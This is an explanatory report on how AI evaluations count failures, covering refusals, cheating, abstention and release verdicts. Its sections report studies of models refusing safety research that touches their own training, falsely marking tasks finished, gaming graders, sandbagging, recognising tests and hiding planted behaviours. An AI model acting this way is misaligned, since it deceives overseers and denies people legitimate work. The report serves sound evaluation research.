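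Suppose B4 had solved 20% of all its attempts (an invented figure) and refused exactly 30%. Its success rate would be 20% if refusals count as failures, 29% if they are dropped, and as high as 50% if it could have solved everything it refused. For a safety team worried about what a criminal might get out of the model, the gap between 20% and 50% matters more than sampling error.

Three of the other models refused less obviously. They stopped engaging after a first attempt, for example by declaring the task impossible or telling the user what to do next. AISI calls these soft refusals, and it isn't clear how many better prompts would have prevented. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025, and the newest from each of the two developers rarely showed these behaviours on the unsolved tasks that AISI scanned. But 31% of the transcripts from one of these newest models contained a warning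 about the developer's usage policy, so a low rate on ten selected tasks doesn't establish that the newest models rarely refuse.

Refusals play a different role in tests of a model's propensities. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would secretly sabotage AI safety research they were asked to help with. They found no confirmed sabotage. A grading model flagged a few cases, but people reviewed some of these and judged all the ones they reviewed to be false positives. They reported refusals separately from sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused outright, particularly when the research would reduce a model's autonomy or contribute to their own training.

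Counting refusals separately from sabotage is right, because openly declining a task is very different from pretending to do it. But refusals also make a count of zero sabotage less reassuring. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 tasks and sabotages none. If all 100 count as opportunities, the 3/*n* rule puts the sabotage rate below 3%. But the model could have sabotaged only the 40 tasks it attempted, and for those the limit is 7.5%. The refused tasks may also be the ones the model objects to most, which a model with a hidden motive would be most likely to sabotage. The other 40 can't show what it would do on those tasks if refusing didn't seem to be an option.

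A second model ran the study's conversations. After a refusal, it could roll the conversation back and try another approach, so a single task could have several branches. Souly and colleagues therefore used three counts: whether the behaviour occurred on the last branch, whether it occurred on any branch, and the average share of branches on which it occurred. If a model refuses on two branches and does the task on the third, its refusal rate for that task is 0% by the first count, 100% by the second and 67% by the third. The last-branch figure partly measures how good the second model is at getting round refusals. It is useful for studying what persistence can achieve, but would badly understate how often users meet a refusal.

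When the tested models worked without a user, they sometimes called the tool that marks a task as finished without attempting the task. An automatic scorer that relied on that tool call would record the task as completed. After two or three reminders to continue, some of the models did the task, so the number of reminders allowed also affects the refusal rate.

### Rules for cheating

CAISI defines cheating a little differently from METR. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, so that the model's solution undermines the measurement. METR's count includes attempts, while CAISI's published rates cover only cheating that produced a successful solution, in two categories. "Solution contamination" means finding the answer, for example in an online walkthrough. "Grader gaming" means satisfying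 the automatic scorer without doing the intended task.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | at least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | at least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | at least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | at least 4.8% |

CAISI calls these figures lower bounds because its search could have missed cases. At 0.3%, the way cheating is counted hardly matters, because it can change a success rate by at most about 0.3 points. On CVE-Bench, models crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. If a model had a reported success rate of 20% on that benchmark, including 4.8 points from cheating, its rate would be 15.2% with cheats counted as failures and 16.0% with cheats excluded.

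CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* treats rare and common violations differently. When violations are rare, evaluators may be able to find the affected trials afterwards and discard them. When they are common across a benchmark, CAISI suggests adding a grader that detects violations and automatically marks those trials as failures. This is practical because discarding many trials causes the trouble that METR had. However, evaluators have to decide what counts as rare, and two who set different thresholds can treat the same trial differently. At a minimum, evaluators should choose one treatment before seeing any results and apply it to every model in the comparison.

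CAISI also recommends telling the model the rules. Following them is then part of the task, which makes it easier to justify counting violations as failures. When instructions are vague, an unexpected solution may only show that the test was badly written. CAISI found that its old instructions for CVE-Bench were both too loose and too strict. They didn't require the model to use the specified flaw, so crashing the server wasn't clearly forbidden. They also forbade looking up any additional information, although a human researcher would reasonably download the program's source code. The new rules allow that download and warn that causing the required damage without using the specified flaw will count as a failure.

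CAISI's rule is right for measuring skill at exploiting a particular vulnerability. An evaluation of the damage an attacker could do should count the crash as a success, preferably reported on its own line, because someone who wants a server offline doesn't care which flaw crashed it.

### Answers that a model doesn't attempt

Tests of factual knowledge can produce unscorable results because a model can say that it doesn't know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. SimpleQA counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it.

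The three classes allow several failure rates. OpenAI published these results for two of its models in September 2025, in a post about hallucination.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Incorrect | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Failure rate if anything other than a correct answer fails | 76% | 78% |
| Failure rate if only incorrect answers fail | 75% | 26% |
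| Incorrect answers as a share of attempted questions | 76% | 54% |

o4-mini does slightly better on the first failure rate but fails almost three times as often on the second. The third excludes unattempted questions. Since a model presumably skips the questions it finds hardest, this rate doesn't estimate how the model would do if it had to answer everything.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that treating abstention as an error encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

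They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% confident should abstain. At 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and based on the results in the table, o4-mini would score −51 points per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. Neither model was told about the penalty before answering, so these scores only illustrate the method.

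SimpleQA's F-score doesn't fully remove the incentive to guess. It is an average that leans towards the lower of two numbers: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With *c* correct answers, *a* attempts and *n* questions, it equals 2*c*/(*a* + *n*). One more guess with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score on average whenever *p* is greater than half the current score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scores about 30%, a guess would raise the score on average if it had more than about a 15% chance of being right.

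Someone has to choose the penalty, and a developer could choose one that suits its model. It makes sense to set the threshold by how much harm an error would do in the intended use, which is greater for drug doses than for pub quizzes. Publishing all three counts lets readers apply a different penalty afterwards, but they can't tell from the counts how the model would have behaved if it had been told about that penalty.

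### Precedents from medicine and forensic science

STARD, a checklist for reporting medical studies of diagnostic tests, includes an item on how researchers handled indeterminate results, both from the test under study and from the reference standard used to judge it. In an AI evaluation, an indeterminate test result corresponds to a trial without a usable response, and an indeterminate reference result to a response on which the human experts can't agree. STARD lets researchers choose how to handle these results as long as they report what they did. That reporting alone would have improved many AI benchmarks.

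*Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) separates invalid results, such as a spoiled blood sample, from valid inconclusive ones, where the test worked but the reading fell between positive and negative. In an AI evaluation, a crash resembles the spoiled sample, and the evaluator can repeat the trial. Dropping an honest "I don't know" discards information about the model, because that answer is more like a valid inconclusive reading.

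A stricter method treats every unreadable result as an error. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) applied it to studies of heart scans, counting an unreadable scan as a missed diagnosis if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if the patient didn't. The scans looked less accurate than in the usual analysis. A hospital choosing a scanner needs to know this because it also has to diagnose the patients whose scans are unreadable.

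Forensic scientists have also argued over how to count inconclusive results, with more at stake. Baldwin and colleagues (2014) asked firearms examiners to compare cartridge cases, the spent metal shells that a gun ejects. Of the 2,178 comparisons between cases from different guns, the examiners correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared a match in 22, and called the other 735 inconclusive.

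| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Dropped | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Only 11 of 1,090 answers (1%) were inconclusive when the cartridge cases came from the same gun, compared with 34% when they came from different guns, so dropping the inconclusive answers was not neutral.

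Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, object to studies that never count an inconclusive answer as an error, because an examiner could then answer "inconclusive" every time and have an error rate of zero. They argue that examiners make a mistake when they call evidence inconclusive although it contains enough information for a decision, and also when they make a decision without enough information. To determine which comparisons contain enough information, they suggest asking a panel of experts in advance or using the majority view of the examiners in the study.

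Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021) reply that two cartridge cases either came from the same gun or didn't. "Inconclusive" corresponds to neither possibility, so they argue that comparing it with the truth makes no sense. Arkes and Koehler also reject counting inconclusive answers as errors. They use signal detection theory, which separates an examiner's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to commit to an answer. On this view, a high inconclusive rate shows caution or limited ability, and researchers should report it separately from errors.

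Dror and Scurich's practical worry applies to AI models too, even though their critics are right that abstentions shouldn't be called errors. A model that declines every hard question, or an agent that declares every hard task impossible, shouldn't get a perfect score. Reporting the abstention rate beside the error rate prevents this. Evaluators can also include some unanswerable items, as τ-bench does with its impossible requests, and report abstentions on answerable and unanswerable items separately. Telling the two apart is often easier than in forensic science, because a task that another model or a person has solved under the same conditions was clearly possible. If no model or person has solved a task, it may be impossible or just very hard, and an evaluator can't yet tell whether an agent was right to give up.

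## False alarms and missed dangers in the overall verdict

Developers use failure rates to reach a verdict on a whole model, such as whether it can help a novice make a known biological weapon. A missed danger is a verdict that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it has one, and the developer may then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, and may lead the developer to delay a useful model or restrict it needlessly.

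Evaluators can rarely measure how often their verdicts are false alarms or missed dangers, because they would need to know whether many models were actually dangerous, and they seldom find out for even one. When a developer restricts a model it judges dangerous, nobody learns what criminals would have done with it. When a developer releases a model and no attack follows, the model may be harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody competent may have tried to misuse it. Evaluators also judge each model only once, often with different tests from those used on earlier models, so there is no series of similar verdicts to score.

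### How evaluators miss dangers

One cause of missed dangers is weak elicitation, which means not doing enough to get a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it the right tools and enough attempts. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists cases in which developers seem to have elicited poorly. When other researchers reran one set of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score rose from 5% to 100%. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model, though Anthropic says the two scores aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research skill rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, so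 they indicate how large the error can be but not how common it is.

Stein-Perlman also believes that Meta's model wasn't dangerous even with the higher score. If so, Meta reached the right verdict from bad evidence. A developer's past verdicts may have been correct largely because its models were still far from any threshold, and developers can't count on that as models improve.

Short deadlines make good elicitation harder. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, had agreed with OpenAI to have five business days to evaluate GPT‑6 Astra but received four. A voluntary standard for outside evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests to fit the time available.

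A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model could do this on human instructions or on its own, for instance to improve its chances of deployment.

Even without sandbagging, a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Evaluators look for signs of recognition in what the model writes, but thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 said it was being tested less often than its predecessor did, which may mean that it recognised fewer tests or only that it commented on them less. Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the effect on the results was still small.

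### How false alarms arise

A model can score well on a test because it has seen the answers. Anthropic corrected a web-research score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 after an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions. When Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed, the model still solved five, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%, a change too small to affect any verdict.

OpenAI had more reason to worry about Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI suspected contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT‑5.6 Sol, so contamination probably wasn't the main reason for its high score. Cheating can also inflate a score, as with METR's three very different time horizons for Sol.

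A third cause is that the test is easier than the real task. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of proposed treaties, reports Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology is much easier than guiding a non-expert through making a weapon. On this view, a low score is much stronger evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. But the argument only works if the model was trying and the evaluators elicited its abilities well, because a sandbagging model also gets a low score.

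### Studies with a planted behaviour

Researchers can measure errors in verdicts by training a behaviour into a model and asking someone else to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 models. They trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model and listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

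With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the most useful tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the target to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. The average depends heavily on which behaviours the researchers plant. With chat access alone, the agent found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the study measures missed dangers but not false alarms. An auditor of a real model would also have ten guesses and no known answer to check them against.

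*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) measured both false alarms and missed dangers. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a hidden password. A second team had to identify those two. To mislead the second team, the first gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

| Methods allowed | Sandbaggers caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
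|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, prompting, probing the model's internals | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Training the models as well | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After the first stage, the searching team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task always restored a sandbagger's full performance, though the team ran out of time to try it everywhere. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Removing it may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what the model can do.

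These figures aren't estimates of how often evaluators would miss a real sandbagger. The first team designed its models to be hard to catch, and the exact 95% interval for one success out of two is about 1% to 99%.

### The burden of proof

When the data don't settle whether a model is dangerous, the verdict depends on the evaluator's choice of null hypothesis, the claim they keep unless the data are strong enough to reject it. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) gives examples in which the null is that a user's input, or a change to a model, is legitimate, which amounts to presuming safety. In Feng and colleagues' test of a model against a limit, by contrast, the null is that the model is dangerous.

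Suppose a developer will release a model only if its failure rate is below 1%, and a perfect grader finds 3 failures in 500 independent trials, or 0.6%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, there would be an 88% chance of three or more failures, so the data don't show that the model is over the limit. There would also be a 26% chance of three or fewer, so the data don't show that it is under the limit either. At the usual 5% significance level, the two rules give these decisions:

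| Failures in 500 trials | Safe unless shown dangerous | Dangerous unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Release | Release |
| 2 to 9 | Release | Withhold |
| 10 or more | Withhold | Withhold |

Each rule protects against one error at the expense of the other.

| True failure rate | Wrong decision | Chance under "safe unless shown dangerous" | Chance under "dangerous unless shown safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
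| 2%, twice the limit | Release (missed danger) | 46% | 0.05% |
| 0.5%, half the limit | Withhold (false alarm) | 0.03% | 71% |

With 5,000 trials instead of 500, each rule would misjudge each of these models less than 1% of the time. The burden of proof therefore matters most when cost or time limits the number of trials.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that studies of whether AI helps people do harm should guard against missed dangers, because overlooking a model that pushes someone past a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. It recommends studies large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect 95% of the time. It also recommends equivalence testing, in which researchers first state how large an effect would matter and then claim safety only if the data rule out effects of that size. The argument is persuasive for biological weapons but less so for minor harms,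 where needless restrictions may do more harm than the failures they prevent.

For very rare dangers, "dangerous unless shown safe" can be impossible to satisfy with ordinary test sets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate *p* and an acceptable one half as large. Each clean result makes the elevated rate slightly less plausible. The number of harmless responses in a row needed to cut the odds of the elevated rate to a fraction τ of their previous value is:

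*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[ (1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2) ]

When *p* is 1%, 138 consecutive harmless responses halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. When *p* is 0.1%, 520 cut them only to 77% of their starting value. If the elevated rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 consecutive harmless responses can't halve the odds. A developer worried about dangers that rare needs other kinds of evidence.

A better attack can help more than a longer test. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of their previous value. Achieving the same reduction with ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 of them at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, its failure would cut the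 odds only to two-thirds. Evaluators seldom know these two success rates for a real method, and studies with planted behaviours are one of the few ways to estimate them.

### A trial with no significant effect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The study, run in the summer of 2025, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

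Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.759), but the trial was too small to show that the models didn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard approximation, detecting that increase 80% of the time would take more than 300 people in each group.

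Other results lean towards a modest benefit. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (*p* = 0.059), and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

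The interval is reassuring only if the limit is high enough. If policymakers tolerated any increase below threefold, the estimate would show that these models were within the limit. If the limit were 1.5 times, the same data would be inconclusive, so the models would pass under a rule of "safe unless shown dangerous" but not under "dangerous unless shown safe".

The trial could understate or overstate the danger. Its participants were novices with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. More skilled users might have gained more, and the models are now more than a year old. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so even finishing every task wouldn't show that a participant could set up the work alone. The trial is still useful evidence against inferring danger directly from benchmark scores. The same generation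 of models did very well on written biology tests, yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Decisions on inconclusive evidence

Developers often respond to inconclusive tests with precautionary ratings. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. In February 2026, the company released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and said the rating was a precaution. Under such a rating, a developer applies stronger safeguards without having found that the model crossed the threshold.

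OpenAI took the same approach at the higher threshold with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary tests and expert assessments were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. A model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary.

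By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The model had built a complete attack on a hardened browser, which let it run commands on the host computer. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary account, and had found and used two previously unknown flaws while working on the rebuilt ExploitBench. These results are much stronger evidence than a high score, because a working attack on a real system can't result from an easy test. Applying the definition still requires judgement, since it refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described only a few.

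OpenAI's later judgement implies that the precaution in August was not a false alarm, but one case can't show how often such precautions turn out to be justified. The Critical verdict did not stop the release. It shifted the argument from the model's capabilities to its safeguards, which OpenAI judged sufficient. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, and further filters cover some of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

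Anthropic words its verdicts on chemical and biological weapons similarly. Its CB-1 threshold concerns help with known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. In the September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it will "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. It used the same wording when it released Sonnet 5.5 with CB-1 protections. In May 2025, before these thresholds existed, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached an earlier danger level and applied the matching safeguards.

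Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 belongs below CB-2 because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Specific weaknesses are better evidence for this verdict than a lack of proof that the model is dangerous. But any mistake in the verdict on Mythos 5.1 carries over to the verdict on Opus 5.5. If poor elicitation caused the weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, the same methods would probably produce them again in Opus 5.5.

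Some verdicts are now graded. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as low rather than very low, because incidents in its hacking tests had made the company less certain. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the earlier card for Mythos Preview, describes a wider shift in Anthropic's policy from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk. A graded verdict can express doubt that a yes-or-no verdict can't, but it is also harder to prove wrong, since almost any later outcome is compatible with a low risk.

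### Whether the results support the verdicts

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers don't explain how they get from results to conclusions. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and came close to the maximum score on the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, without stating what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind reported multiple-choice scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones it based its verdict on.

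OpenAI's account of Astra is more concrete than these 2025 examples because it describes what the model did and why the company rebuilt a test. But neither the August nor the September announcement says what result would have led to the opposite verdict.

Developers and evaluators can reply that no single result could settle such a question, so a verdict has to combine many kinds of evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize beyond a test's specific settings, but he still thinks there is strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety. According to Kumari, Anthropic said in its risk report that it would keep parallel lines of argument, such as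 those based on monitoring after release, that don't depend on realistic tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It gives four arguments for this: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and tests of these models. Each argument alone supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

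Combining evidence in this way can work very well, but only if the errors have different causes. Suppose that each of three tests misses a certain danger 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, for example because the model recognises tests, all three still miss it 30% of the time. Kaur similarly argues that when a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, more results from that strategy add little. Counting any one flag as a detection also increases false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, three independent tests together flag 27% of them.

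Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, accepts that the science is too immature for verdicts that outsiders could simply check. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can judge for themselves. She concedes that her own organisation's report on the Hugging Face incident left out its prompts and code.

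Her proposal addresses part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, because readers who can see the evidence can check whether a conclusion follows from it. But a developer could still move the threshold after seeing the results. To prevent that, the developer would have to state in writing, before testing, which combinations of results would count as crossing the threshold. Experts could still decide how much weight to give unexpected findings.

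## Which shared definitions make results comparable across developers

A threshold set before testing constrains a developer's verdict on its own model. Customers and regulators also compare models from different developers, which requires failure rates that measure the same thing. One proposal is for a single organisation to run a common protocol on every model, as Epoch AI does for several capability benchmarks. Another is to let evaluators design their own tests, as long as they define the estimand and publish enough detail for others to recompute the rate. Sceptics think most published rates differ in so many ways that nobody should compare them.

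The sceptics can draw much of their evidence from Chouldechova and colleagues, who also point out that a lot of red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, isn't meant to measure anything. A single harmful answer proves that the model can give one, regardless of how many attempts were made.

### Two conditions for a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if comparing their estimands would be sound evidence for the claim at hand (*conceptual coherence*) and each published rate accurately measures its own estimand (*measurement validity*).

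To check the first condition, they describe a test by its threat model, which has three parts: the true success criterion *s*, the distribution of attack goals *D*, and the conditions *C*, such as the attacker's resources and information. The rule for combining attempts then completes the estimand. For a rate within *k* attempts, it is:

*α* = P(at least one of *k* responses meets *s*, for a goal drawn from *D*, under conditions *C*)

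Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response fails this condition because *k* differs. But the two tests only have to match in the ways that matter to the claim. A company choosing a chatbot wants to compare models with their own filters on, while a researcher comparing training methods wants all the filters off. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one would help neither of them.

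The second condition can fail even when every model gets the same requests and is scored by the same counting rule. In Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods, models often answered the 160 "harmful" requests without a jailbreak. The success rate for unmodified requests ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B, and reached 80% to 94% in certain categories, including adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that answering many of them, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, would not violate any reasonable reading of the providers' policies. A model with a higher attack success rate on such a test may simply be more helpful.

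### What the guidance standardises

Official guidance so far covers what evaluators should document more often than how they should count failures. NIST released its guide to benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST expects to write guidance on other types of evaluation later. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best-practice document, which builds on the NIST guide and still cites the draft version.

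The International Network separates how a model generates its answers from how the evaluator grades them. It wants every model graded with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, but prompts and settings may vary with the evaluator's aim. An evaluator studying how models respond to a particular prompt should use that prompt for all of them, while one measuring the most each model can do should look for the prompt that suits each model.

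| Choice | What the International Network recommends | What it leaves to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Inspect them by hand where possible, and use a power analysis to decide how many to use | The minimum number |
| Trials | Run several per item and document how many | How many |
| Combining trials | Choose pass@*k*, a majority or an average to suit the aim, and document the choice | Which one to publish |
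| Grader | Check it against human judgements on a representative sample | How much agreement is enough |
| Refusals and cheating | Look for both in the transcripts, and try to prevent cheating | Whether to count them as failures |
| Faulty runs | Document the fault and any remedy | Whether to rerun the affected trials |
| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | Which population the interval covers |

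Two evaluators could follow all of this advice on the same benchmark and still publish rates that aren't comparable. One might report pass@10 and exclude refusals, while the other reports an average and counts refusals as failures. Readers could at least see the difference in the documentation.

Tailoring prompts to each model also makes results less precise. The International Network advises evaluators to tune on one set of items and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests 20% to 30% of the items for the reported set, but it accepts that a large benchmark needs a smaller share for tuning. In the invented test of 200 harmful requests, reporting on a quarter of the items would leave 50 requests and double the standard error, from 0.86 to about 1.7 percentage points.

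Even with the same grader, a comparison is unfair if the grader's error rates differ between models. A representative sample that pools all the models could hide this difference.

The guidance also leaves out most of the safety rates people want to compare. The International Network excludes tests of safeguards (including refusal tests), agents and propensities, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too. It also excludes the interpretation of results. The guidance gives developers no agreed way to count jailbreaks, prompt injections or acts of sabotage.

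The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (the result holds in real-world conditions) and reproducibility (another team would get the same result). These requirements apply to each evaluation separately, so one developer could meet them with a rate per response and another with a rate per session. Compliance would not make the two rates comparable.

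MLCommons, an industry consortium, goes further by specifying how its safety benchmark, AILuminate, counts failures. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, tests each chatbot with single-turn prompts in twelve hazard categories and scores it by the share of responses that break the benchmark's written rules. A system earns the top grade if that share is below 0.1%. The lower grades depend on how its rate compares with that of a reference system built from open models. Everyone who uses the benchmark therefore works with the same definition of failure, denominator and grader. However, the relative grades change meaning when MLCommons changes the reference system, and single-turn prompts reveal little about persistent attackers or conversations that gradually become harmful.

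### How far a shared name can mislead

Two developers can report scores on the same benchmark without having run the same test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* shows this for GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice questions and is among the simplest benchmarks. Four public implementations phrase the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

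These differences were not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size without changing the implementation. With 198 questions answered once each, the ordinary standard error at 77% is 3.0 points, so a six-point gap between two runs is not unusual. Epoch AI also found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs. For simple tests given to modern reasoning models, scores reported under the same benchmark name seem fairly comparable, though gaps of a few points are too small to rank models by.

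An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools and passes its actions to the computer. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the scaffold changed GPT‑5's score by up to 11 points (55 of the benchmark's 500 problems) and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. The software interface can have an even larger effect. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks, notes that scores collected from outside sources generally come from different scaffolds.

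Scores reported under the same model name may also not be comparable, because several companies host the same open models. Epoch AI found that scores varied with the host for every model it tested. One host didn't receive the setting for gpt-oss's reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at "low", "medium" and "high". Others cut answers short or returned errors when they were busy.

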